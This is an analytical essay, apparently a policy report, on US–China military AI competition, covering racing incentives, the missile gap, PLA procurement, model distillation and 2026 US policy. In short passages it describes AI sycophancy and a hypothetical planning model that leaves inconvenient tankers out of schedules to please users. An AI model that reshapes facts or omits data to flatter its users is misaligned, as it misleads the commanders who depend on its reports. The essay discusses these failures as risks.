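All of these results follow from the models' assumptions, and nobody has measured the enmity or decisiveness of a real military competition. Most of the models also assume a single prize and a disaster that ruins everyone. Those assumptions fit a navy's fuel-planning software poorly, though they may better fit AI that could threaten a nuclear force. The most robust result is probably that hostility makes states less careful, since it holds in both models that vary what each side knows about capabilities.

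### Does fear of rivals change real decisions?

According to the Congressional Research Service, senior Pentagon officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons, but they have said it may be compelled to do so if its competitors do. Certain autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. To speed up the process, the deputy defense secretary can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need". A law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

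Scharre quotes Robert Work, who later set up Project Maven, asking in 2016 how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines turned out to make decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Work was considering whether a force might have to accept worse decisions to keep up with a rival's speed.

Statements like these are weak evidence about causes, because an official who wants money or fewer rules has a reason to bring up a rival. Experiments can provide stronger evidence. In survey experiments published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that the American public was more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when other countries or non-state groups were developing them, which is evidence that the fear itself can change people's minds. But members of the public don't sign security authorizations and won't have to answer for an accident. Officers might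 be harder to sway for that reason, or easier to sway because they would have to fight the rival.

The historical evidence is mixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 led President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite program that he had not considered urgent. A test failed that December, and the United States reached orbit early the next year. This is a good example of a government hurrying because of news about a close rival, though a failed satellite launch is a relatively mild disaster.

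Emery-Xu and colleagues also give the example of the first atomic bomb, where the stakes were much higher. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some worry remained, and the United States tested the bomb anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the choice partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. That can explain why the project began and why it moved so fast, but it is a poor explanation of the test itself, which took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then the United States had other reasons to go ahead, including the war with Japan, so a program that starts from fear of a rival may continue after the rival is gone.

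The evidence that deadlines cut into testing is clearer. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 US service members. Auditors found that schedule pressure had led the program to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre uses the case to show how haste can make a force skip tests, but the haste came from a funding deadline. Fear of a rival could plausibly lead a force to skip tests too, but the Osprey case doesn't show that it does.

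### Is there an AI arms race?

Scharre thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for the competition in military AI. He uses the definition of the political scientist Michael Wallace, who reserved the term for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast because of their competition. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes as much as 25. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget.

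The estimate is now six years old, so we can't use it to judge whether the description fits today. Spending is also an awkward test for AI because private companies pay for most of the development, and much of what they build has nothing to do with weapons. An armed force could change how it fights by using commercial software, with little effect on its budget.

Scharre's more important claim is that competition can be dangerous without being an arms race. States might automate more and more of their operations just to keep up with each other's speed, until people can no longer control how a war escalates or ends. Similarly, automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices move too fast, but states at war have no regulator that can stop the fighting.

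States may also field systems before they have tested them properly. Armed forces are used to accidents, which accounted for nearly a third of US military deaths between 2006 and 2020, so they may tolerate considerable unreliability in a tool they want. Scharre expects the pressure to field systems early to be worst in wartime. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that smaller wars could also push forces towards less safe AI, although they say this depends heavily on how much the safety measures reduce speed and capability.

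A slow bureaucracy can still make hasty decisions. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from conception to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight, a decision the Pentagon's top acquisition official later called "acquisition malpractice".

The dispute over the term "arms race" matters because, in the game with two navies, each side rushes if it thinks the other is likely enough to be rushing. An official who announces that an arms race has begun may persuade Congress to pay for more AI, but may also persuade the rival to skip its trials. Scharre recommends that governments avoid such claims and show that they take testing seriously, for example by spending money on it, which is harder to fake than a speech if the rival can see the spending.

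In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Gilad Abiri rejects the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win at AI. Abiri argues that this belief depends on three false assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules slow innovation, and that going faster without them makes a country more secure. The performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, which suggests that a country would be giving up its safeguards for a very short lead. Companies also report that well-designed rules can make development smoother. Without rules, dangerous capabilities may spread to everyone, including adversaries and terrorists.

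The point about short leads is strong, because a lead that lasts only a few months does less harm to the side that trails. If the loss from trailing in the game drops from 10 to 5, each navy should wait whatever it expects the other to do, because rushing brings a loss of 6.

But the performance gap is between AI models, and Abiri writes mainly about the rules for companies that develop them. An armed force also needs trained people and new procedures, which took years in Maven's case, so a force that starts late could trail its rival for a long time even if it can buy an equally good model.

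### Could the careful side simply lose?

One argument against restraint is that it only works if the rival shows some too. In the game, a navy scores worst when it waits while its rival rushes. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US government, expected Russia and China to test their systems less than the United States before fielding them. If that is right, an American decision to wait might not lead others to wait.

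Some people also argue that leading is the way to be safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses a version of this argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wanted the United States to compete hard for a healthy lead in advanced AI and then give up part of it for safety if necessary. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this argument some support, because in it a leader with a large enough lead takes every precaution.

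Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would stand by while the United States pulled so far ahead, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would use its lead to improve safety. The second doubt matters for military AI in general, because a leader who still fears losing the lead may never feel that there is time to spare. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that a hostile rival may respond to a lead by taking more risks if it is not too far behind.

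Still, a state that faces a ruthless and competent rival may be right to take some risks that it would otherwise avoid. This argument assumes, though, that the rival's untested system works. A rushed planning program that sends tankers to the wrong port gives its owner no lead. Scharre makes the related point that testing can make AI more effective as well as safer. A navy needs some idea of whether its rival is really rushing, and of how well the rival's software would work in a war, before it gives up its own trials.

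## How well do armed forces judge how far ahead a rival is?

In the late 1950s the United States badly misjudged how fast the Soviet Union was building missiles that could reach American cities. The Soviets announced their first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. By the end of the year the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was forecasting 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, and US Air Force intelligence 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead.

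The forecasts soon came down but were still far too high. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode, reproduces a comparison of the intelligence agencies' early 1960 forecasts with what analysts later found had existed.

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
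| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The main forecast of Soviet ICBM numbers for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, and analysts took this as a sign that they would soon deploy it in large numbers. But the missile was so cumbersome that Soviet leaders fielded only a handful while their engineers worked on a smaller one.

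Earlier forecasts had also counted what the Soviets could build, and many people mistook this for what the Soviets would build. In January 1960 the defense secretary told Congress that the agencies had begun to estimate the number the Soviets would probably build instead. The forecasts in the table date from just after that change, so it clearly wasn't enough to make them accurate.

In the spring of 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, estimated that building a large missile force would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of them. But American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so people who believed the missiles existed could argue that they were in the areas not photographed.

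Better photographs settled most of the argument. The first fully successful US spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights over it. A new estimate in September 1961, included in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), lowered the estimated number of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Its forecast for mid-1963, 75 to 125 launchers, included the true figure. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50 launchers in 1961 and 250 by mid-1963.

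### Who gained, and what the United States built

The Air Force could expect more money for its missiles and bombers if the Soviet threat looked large. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for the same budget, gave lower figures, but even their forecast of about 50 Soviet launchers for mid-1961 was more than ten times too high. John F. Kennedy and other Democrats used the gap to attack the Republican administration before the 1960 election. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also benefited, because his boasts about mass-producing missiles made his country look stronger than it was.

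None of this proves that anyone lied. The Arms Control Association article acknowledges that the motives are hard to establish, and the CIA's internal *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) partly blamed the impression that real Soviet successes had made. Still, the service with the most to gain from a high estimate gave the highest one and kept to it after the evidence changed.

After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen programs for strategic attack. Kennedy accelerated the Navy's Polaris program twice in early 1961, to a total of 29 submarines carrying 464 missiles, according to Shapley's *Promise and Power*, a biography of his defense secretary. He also backed the Air Force's new Minuteman missile even though there was no missile gap, according to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*. The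 government would have had less reason to hurry if it had known there were four Soviet launchers, though some of the buildup would have made sense anyway because missiles on submarines are hard to destroy in a surprise attack.

### When the rival was closer than anyone thought

Armed forces can also underestimate their rivals, as the United States had done ten years earlier. In 1948 its intelligence agencies thought the Soviets would most probably have an atomic bomb by mid-1953. Analysts repeated that date on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, according to the CIA. They gave it again after the test, in a paper written three days before President Truman told the public about it, according to the National Security Archive. Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had predicted that the Soviets would take 20 years, and Truman had thought they would never succeed,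 according to an article in War on the Rocks, a national security website.

The surprise also helped to produce NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper that called for a huge increase in military spending. The surprise may have made the missile gap easier to believe, too. During that debate, Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* argued that the real gap might be larger than officials admitted, because people had underestimated Soviet technology before.

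In the 1960s American analysts underestimated the number of Soviet ICBM launchers by about as much as they had overestimated it in the 1950s, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, although the error was smaller as a share of the much larger Soviet force. They had not recognised how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match American missiles. Wohlstetter (1974) argued that the underestimates lasted far longer than the missile gap had.

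So no simple rule, such as halving every alarming forecast, would correct these mistakes. In the game with two navies, rushing became the better choice once the chance that the rival was rushing passed one third, and a bad estimate can easily change which option an official picks.

Military AI is also harder to count than missiles. Launch sites need railways, concrete and thousands of workers, which satellites can photograph. But a headquarters that regularly uses AI looks much the same from above as one that doesn't.

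### What has China's military adopted?

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), say a good deal in public about the AI they want but much less about what their units use every day. The easiest evidence to find is what they put on display. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes a September 2025 parade where the PLA displayed ground robots, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted jets. A parade shows that the vehicles have been built, but not that they work well or that ordinary units have them.

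Announcements are even weaker evidence of how far ahead a rival is. *Китайский военный ИИ во время испытаний превзошел реальных командиров*, a short Russian news item by Ageev, reports that China's National University of Defense Technology has built a "digital chief of staff". In simulated amphibious assaults, it reportedly sped up decisions by 43 percent and stayed more than 90 percent accurate under jamming. The comparison involved five officers, and the developers ran it themselves. The item also reports that battalions are already receiving the system but gives no checkable source.

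Purchasing documents are better evidence, since a buyer has little reason to ask for something it doesn't want. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The requests varied widely. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and another was for a tool to predict how political events abroad would develop. Many were for tools to find submarines or to combine data from several sensors to track ships.

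Most of the PLA's requests had small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months to deliver. The PLA seems to be experimenting, trying many cheap things and expecting a lot of them to fail. Critics of the Pentagon have been asking it to do roughly the same.

But a request doesn't show whether anyone delivered a working product or whether soldiers used it. Probasco and colleagues say they can't measure adoption or quality. They had no classified documents and found no requests for major weapons. They also counted data storage and some ordinary hardware as "AI-related". The documents have since gone offline, and the researchers don't cite them individually, so outsiders would struggle to check the work.

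Contract awards are a step closer to actual use. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 notices of AI-related awards to 1,560 organisations over the same two years. Eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with long-standing ties to the military, which suggests that the PLA still relies on its usual suppliers. CSET's earlier *Harnessed Lightning* found 343 AI-related equipment contracts in records from 2020, a small fraction of all purchases. The two studies counted different things, so comparing their totals doesn't show how fast AI purchasing has grown.

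Together, these sources are strong evidence that the PLA is testing AI for almost everything, but weak evidence that it depends on AI for any particular task. Routine security may be an exception. One request was for more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses, and China already leads in facial recognition, so equipment like this could go straight into service.

### What Chinese military writers say about AI

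The PLA's official newspaper, PLA Daily, is surprisingly frank about the problems. Its November 2026 article on uncertainty in AI-assisted command, *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性*, granted that AI lets commanders see further, calculate faster and strike more precisely. But it argued that AI has hidden the uncertainty in every link of the chain of command rather than removed it. For example, a commander might see a tidy map of enemy ships without knowing that the software had guessed where two of them were.

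The paper had already warned in June that "AI sycophancy", the tendency of models to alter facts to suit what a user already believes, was a severe threat (Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). American officers similarly worry about models that are convincing but wrong.

PLA Daily also insists that commanders stay in charge. For War on the Rocks' *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations in Japan, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles. The number of articles that gave a human commander the final say over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

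The paper's AI-related articles also increased over the same years, from 967 to 2,513. If the articles about commanders all belong to that larger group, their share rose only from about 5 percent to 6 percent, so caution may not have increased sharply. Lim's counts also depend on keywords, so they can't distinguish a serious argument from a stock phrase.

PLA Daily is also limited as a source because it belongs to the body that runs the armed forces. Its articles are good evidence of what the leadership wants officers to hear, but much poorer evidence of what officers believe or how many trials a system goes through before a unit gets it. A US commission expected China to test its systems less than the United States does. The articles cast some doubt on that expectation but don't refute it.

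Chinese criticism of American haste needs to be read even more carefully. In September 2026 CNN reported that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted a scholar in Shanghai on the danger of putting speed before verification. The point is fair, but a state newspaper has an obvious interest in making it about the United States.

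What the PLA tries to buy is the clearest sign that it fears trailing the United States. Probasco and colleagues found a persistent interest in countering American strengths, above all submarines and satellites. An American admiral may see the same purchases as preparation for an attack.

### What slows the PLA down

Unreliable data may be the PLA's most serious problem. Lim argues that political control makes honest reporting dangerous. An officer who fears punishment may exaggerate a unit's readiness, and an AI system that learns from such reports will repeat the exaggeration. *Китай хоче замінити генералів штучним інтелектом, і це рецепт катастрофи*, a Ukrainian news article from UNIAN, summarizes Lim's argument that the result could be worse than an ordinary false report because it would look as though a machine had checked it. The US Army has trouble with scattered and unlabelled data,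 but engineers can fix that more easily than officers' fear of reporting honestly.

The PLA also wants American chips. Its requests name products from Nvidia and AMD, and some ask for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained them on US hardware. McFaul and Bresnick use these documents in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* to argue for tighter export controls. They published it two days before a congressional committee was due to discuss several such bills. It is hard to tell from the requests how much the PLA would lose without these chips, since a buyer may ask for the best product and make do with another.

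The PLA is also short of experienced commanders. In January 2026 China's defense ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with much operational experience. Five of the six officers Xi Jinping appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are now gone. The purge goes well beyond that group. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China described widespread removals of generals and admirals, according to Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*.

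The PLA has an unusual reason to want AI. Its leaders have long doubted their officers' judgment, and Probasco and colleagues think decision-support systems appeal to them partly as a way to compensate for poor judgment. This is risky because officers with poor judgment are also the least able to notice when the software is wrong, and Chinese doctrine still holds them responsible for the result.

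Formal rules on AI seem to be less of an obstacle. China has no published set of military AI principles like the five the Pentagon adopted in 2020, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, although it has called in general terms for safety and control. Its purchasing rules can still be an obstacle, because many of the requests are open only to companies that have operated for at least three years, which excludes some of the newest AI firms.

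### Who is ahead?

How far ahead a rival seems depends on what one measures, as it did with missiles. The Soviets tested the first ICBM and launched the first satellite, but the United States put an ICBM into service in September 1959, four months before the Soviets did, and never had fewer ICBMs than they did during the supposed missile gap. In the September 1961 estimate, the Soviets had few ICBMs but 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most within reach of Europe, so West Germans had far more reason than Americans to worry about the Soviet missile force.

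The common measures of military AI give a similarly mixed picture of the United States and China.

| Measure | What the evidence suggests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | The United States leads narrowly | Whether soldiers use the model, and how well |
| Number of systems | Unclear, because public records list projects and contracts rather than working systems | Quality, and how many projects fail |
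| Share of units using AI | US use is wide and growing, and there is no good public figure for the PLA | What the units use it for |
| Results in combat | The United States has much more experience | How either side would do against the other |

On the first measure, the Pentagon's December 2025 report still put US models ahead but said that China had narrowed the gap in 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2025). *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) reports that the gap on Arena, a ranking in which people vote for the better of two models' answers, has fallen from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. This general ranking is only a rough guide to military value, because few voters are testing the models on military tasks such as planning a convoy.

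Comparing the two militaries by their use of AI in combat favors the United States, largely because the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. US forces used AI in the war with Iran, but success there is weak evidence of how they would perform against China near the Chinese coast.

A state could easily have slightly better AI models than its rival but use them much less. Suppose one state has the best model but uses it in only a tenth of its headquarters, while its rival uses a slightly worse model in half of its own. The rival may well have the stronger force, since wide use can be an advantage in itself. Probasco and colleagues similarly warn that better American models don't guarantee that the US military will be better at deploying AI.

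Even comparisons of military AI spending differ. Nurkin and Konaev wrote in 2022 that the PLA's AI budget seemed to match that of the US military, and cited an estimate that China spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems and equipment. Scharre used an estimate for the Pentagon's AI research in 2020 that was about three times that amount. Both figures could be right, because they cover different kinds of spending.

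This helps to explain how well-informed people can reach opposite conclusions. In 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just left a job as a Pentagon software chief, said that the United States had already lost the AI contest to China. Nurkin and Konaev rejected this as fatalism. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy refers to an American lead. Chaillan's claim and the Pentagon's are more than four years apart, and one could be based on bureaucracy and the other on models. Both also work as arguments for moving faster, either to catch up or to stay in front, so the estimate of who is ahead probably isn't what decides the policy.

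### How copying a model shortens a lead

A rival can copy much of what a model does without stealing the model itself. In **distillation**, developers train a weaker "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". They send the teacher many questions, collect its answers (ideally with the reasoning behind them), and train the student to respond in the same way. This saves much of the data and computing that the teacher's makers had to pay for. It works even if the teacher's inner workings are secret, because the student needs only the answers.

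Elbaum's example is a 2023 experiment in which Stanford researchers produced a capable small model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. The comparison is a little misleading because the researchers started with Llama and trained it further on answers from an OpenAI model, so the $600 covered only the further training. This method, called distillation, makes it cheap to catch up, but only for a developer that already has a decent model and access to a better one.

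In early 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using those answers to build a competing model. But training one model on another's answers, called distillation, is a standard technique, and companies often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

How much of China's progress comes from copying is uncertain. Elbaum calls distillation a major driver of the narrowing gap, but the Arena figures aren't enough to confirm this, because the gap would also narrow if Chinese engineers were simply getting better.

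Elbaum wants the Pentagon to protect its head start by getting exclusive access to important new models before the public does, and by adapting them to military work more quickly. The second idea may matter more. For an armed force, a lead in use is roughly

time to copy the model + rival's time to adopt the copy − own time to adopt the original.

Suppose Chinese developers need six months to copy a new American model and the PLA needs another six to put it into regular use. If the Pentagon adopts the original in seven months, it leads by five months. If it takes 18 months, as a security approval alone can, it trails by six. In that case, three months of exclusive access would still leave the Pentagon three months behind.

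The Pentagon can measure its own adoption time. It can also make a reasonable guess at how long copying a model takes, because Chinese companies release many of their models publicly. But it has very little evidence about the PLA's adoption time, since a contract that requires a prototype in three months doesn't show when, or whether, a brigade will start to rely on it.

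## What did the United States decide in 2026?

An armed force has little control over how fast a rival adopts a copied model, but it can speed up its own adoption. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to do so. His AI strategy, a six-page memo, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Hegseth and the president issued more orders during the year, most of them also aimed at faster adoption. Meanwhile, auditors reported that two offices responsible for catching mistakes had lost much of their staff or never hired them.

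### The January strategy

The strategy's most concrete requirement is that the Pentagon be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. The Department of War told its Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the Pentagon's shared AI tools, to work with suppliers to make this possible. Meeting the 30-day target is to be a primary criterion when the Pentagon chooses which models to buy. The target is ambitious because a security approval alone can take up to 18 months, and ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil almost seven months after OpenAI announced it.

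The rule can be defended on safety grounds as well as military ones. The strategy says that models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", so a headquarters that keeps an old model out of caution may be keeping the one that makes more mistakes. That is probably true on average, but a new model can still be worse than the old one at a particular job, such as reading fuel tables, so each new model has to be tested. If a leading model comes out every month, testers will finish with one at about the time they have to start on the next.

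The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The board can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that the Pentagon made for itself, which presumably include contracting procedures and an office's demand for extra trials. It can't waive laws, such as those requiring operational and live-fire testing of major weapons, but it can pass other obstacles to more senior officials. The phrase "non-statutory requirements" seems broad enough to cover parts of Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, although the directive has its own waiver process.

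In a January speech at SpaceX, Hegseth called the board a "SWAT team". He said obstacles to data sharing, security approval, testing and contracting "are now treated as operational risks", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. This is another way of describing the risk of inaction. The description is fair when a security review keeps a working tool from soldiers who need it, but it doesn't help anyone tell which tools work.

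A later memo dealt with how officials say no. Hegseth signed it on 28 September to speed up the approval of defenses against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes several changes:

- Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system.
- Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to a task force.
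- If tests show that the risk is low or manageable, officials will give interim approval while the remaining paperwork is done.
- If an official takes more than 30 days to answer, the person who asked must tell Hegseth's front office.

This memo is meant to hold officials responsible for delay as well as failure, so it addresses slow adoption more directly than another speech about urgency would. Arguably it only balances their incentives, because the official who signs a security approval already accepts responsibility for a breach. But it could overcorrect, because Hegseth's office will be told about slow answers, while ExecutiveGov's description of the memo mentions no similar reporting of hasty ones.

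The January strategy creates a similar problem with its metrics. It requires metrics for how fast projects deploy AI, how many people use it and how much it helps with missions. Future funding is to depend mainly on use and mission impact. Mission impact is the most useful of these, but it is very hard to measure, since a campaign can succeed for many reasons besides a planning tool. Users are easy to count, so their number may end up mattering most. The strategy doesn't require anyone to count errors or accidents.

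### Seven projects and one missed deadline

Hegseth chose seven "pace-setting projects" to show the rest of the Pentagon how quickly it should work. Each has a single leader who reports progress every month.

| Project | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
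| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulations prepare forces for rivals that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Deterrence moves from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Three million staff get access to leading commercial models |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents take on office work |

The projects range from paperwork to deterrence, yet the strategy holds all of them to the same standard of speed. A wrong travel form wastes an afternoon. A wrong prediction of how a nuclear-armed rival will react to "dynamic pressure" could start a war, and the strategy doesn't ask for stronger evidence before commanders rely on such a prediction. (It also says almost nothing about what Project Grant would do in practice.)

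Users were supposed to give the first demonstrations within six months, by 9 July. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon missed that deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August. Some of the work was progressing. GenAI.mil had opened before the strategy came out, and in June the Pentagon announced that it would field a network of AI agents for battle management. Still, the Pentagon had chosen these projects as its examples of speed, and without a public explanation it is hard to tell whether it missed the deadline because of technical problems, bureaucracy or an unrealistic date.

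### What does "imperfect alignment" mean?

In the strategy, Hegseth explicitly chooses speed over caution, telling the Pentagon that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, which has two plausible readings here.

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system's behavior matches what its designers or users intend. Tomer Atzili, the Navy official who contrasted the risks of action and inaction, used "misalignment" in this sense. Suppose a planning model learns that its users like neat schedules, so it leaves out the tankers that don't fit. It is badly aligned even if its arithmetic is right. On this reading, Hegseth was telling commanders to accept some AI that doesn't behave as intended rather than wait for better systems.

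Officials also use the word for agreement among offices, plans and policies. Elsewhere, the strategy describes itself as "aligned with" the president's AI plan and orders the AI office to make sure that existing policy "aligns with" the new directives. On this reading, Hegseth was telling offices to stop waiting for everybody to agree.

The second reading fits the context better, because the rest of the paragraph is about learning speed and adoption rates, not the behavior of models. Hegseth also used nearly the same sentence in the SpaceX speech, where he complained about committees that take months or years, according to KJZZ. But the technical meaning is so common in AI that many people who carry out the strategy will probably assume it, and the text doesn't rule it out.

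The difference may be smaller in practice than it looks. An office that goes ahead without agreement from its testers or lawyers is more likely to field a model that misbehaves.

On either reading, Hegseth did not say how much imperfection is acceptable. "Imperfect" could cover anything from a clumsy summary to a drone that attacks the wrong ship. In the game with two navies, the better choice depended on the rival and the stakes, but Hegseth gave one answer for every project and every rival.

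### The president's memorandum

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration and has four "pillars".

**Adoption** means giving staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". **Adaptation** means using commercial or open-source AI where possible and adjusting it to the task. **Assurance** means making sure the AI works and stays under the government's control. **Accountability** means that commanders and agency heads remain responsible for how their people use AI, and that their people must not use it for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

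The assurance pillar bears most directly on the risk of action. It requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the memorandum defines each word. A naval fuel-planning model would be reliable if it calculated the totals correctly under given conditions, such as a normal week. It would be robust if it still did well after an enemy sank two tankers. It would be steerable if its makers or users could shape its internal behavior to pursue the goals they set, such as saving ammunition at the cost of time. It would be controllable if the staff could see that it was going wrong and correct it. The pillar also calls for testing and contracts that prevent a company from disabling or altering a system without the government's approval.

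"Steerable" comes close to what researchers mean by "aligned". If Hegseth's sentence was about the behavior of models, the president's memorandum is hard to reconcile with it, because the memorandum requires models to be steerable and orders agencies to bring their policies into line. But it sets no minimum for any of the four qualities, so an official in a hurry could decide that a model was steerable enough and deploy it the same week.

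Several duties in the memorandum have owners and deadlines.

| Duty | Who is responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09 | Defense secretary | 3 September |
| Issue rules for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | 3 September |
| Plan for more computing power and an AI test range | President's science adviser and the budget director | 3 September |
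| Change buying procedures so that new models arrive quickly | Defense secretary and intelligence chiefs | 3 October |
| Write a joint strategy for AI risk and basic security | Defense secretary, director of national intelligence and head of the National Security Agency | 3 October |
| Submit standard methods for testing AI | Defense secretary, through the head of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence | 3 October |
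| Research ways to make AI more reliable and steerable | "Agencies" | None |

The memorandum specifies no funding amount for any of these duties. All of it depends on the funding Congress provides, and it repeats that condition for the test range and the research.

The memorandum doesn't direct any funding for assurance, as Kane and Chaudhry point out. Their complaint that it doesn't say which office is responsible for assurance goes a little too far, because it does name people to write the test methods and the risk strategy. However, it doesn't name anyone who has to check a particular model before a headquarters starts to use it.

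People also disagree about how much the memorandum changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls it a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* gives two milder assessments. Michael Horowitz, who worked on these policies in the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change, because the Biden memorandum also kept people responsible for what AI does. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the new memorandum requires both speed and safeguards.

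Nguyen does point to one real change. The Biden administration sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, whereas under the new approach the national security agencies test models themselves and write assurance requirements into their contracts. In-house testers can try a model on secret military tasks that outsiders never see. The drawback is that an organisation under orders to field models quickly will also be testing them.

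Based on the memorandum's text alone, Horowitz has the stronger argument. Although the memorandum opens by attacking "undue bureaucracy," it asks for a good deal of caution. But Horowitz also doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

In April, the military revised its doctrine for choosing targets without a public announcement. A Bloomberg report republished by NDTV says the doctrine has a new chapter on the future, which describes an expected move from today's human-in-the-loop systems, where a person starts each action, to human-on-the-loop systems, "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

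According to the chapter, US forces may even have to adopt "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI. This is the reasoning of the navy that rushes because its rival might, but here it appears in official guidance rather than in a speech. However, "may require" is only a forecast and doesn't authorise any weapons.

The same document tells forces to avoid relying too much on AI without human oversight, and an appendix adds that automation can't replace human thinking. The doctrine also indicates that full autonomy may be coming. It says that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and that the military needs "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for it, but it doesn't provide them, so someone else will have to write them.

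Those rules would most naturally go into Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. The president's deadline for an update passed on 3 September. By early December there was no public report of a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to US policy. The Pentagon may have finished a draft without releasing it. Horowitz said that officials had expected an update even before the president ordered one, but that its contents were unknown.

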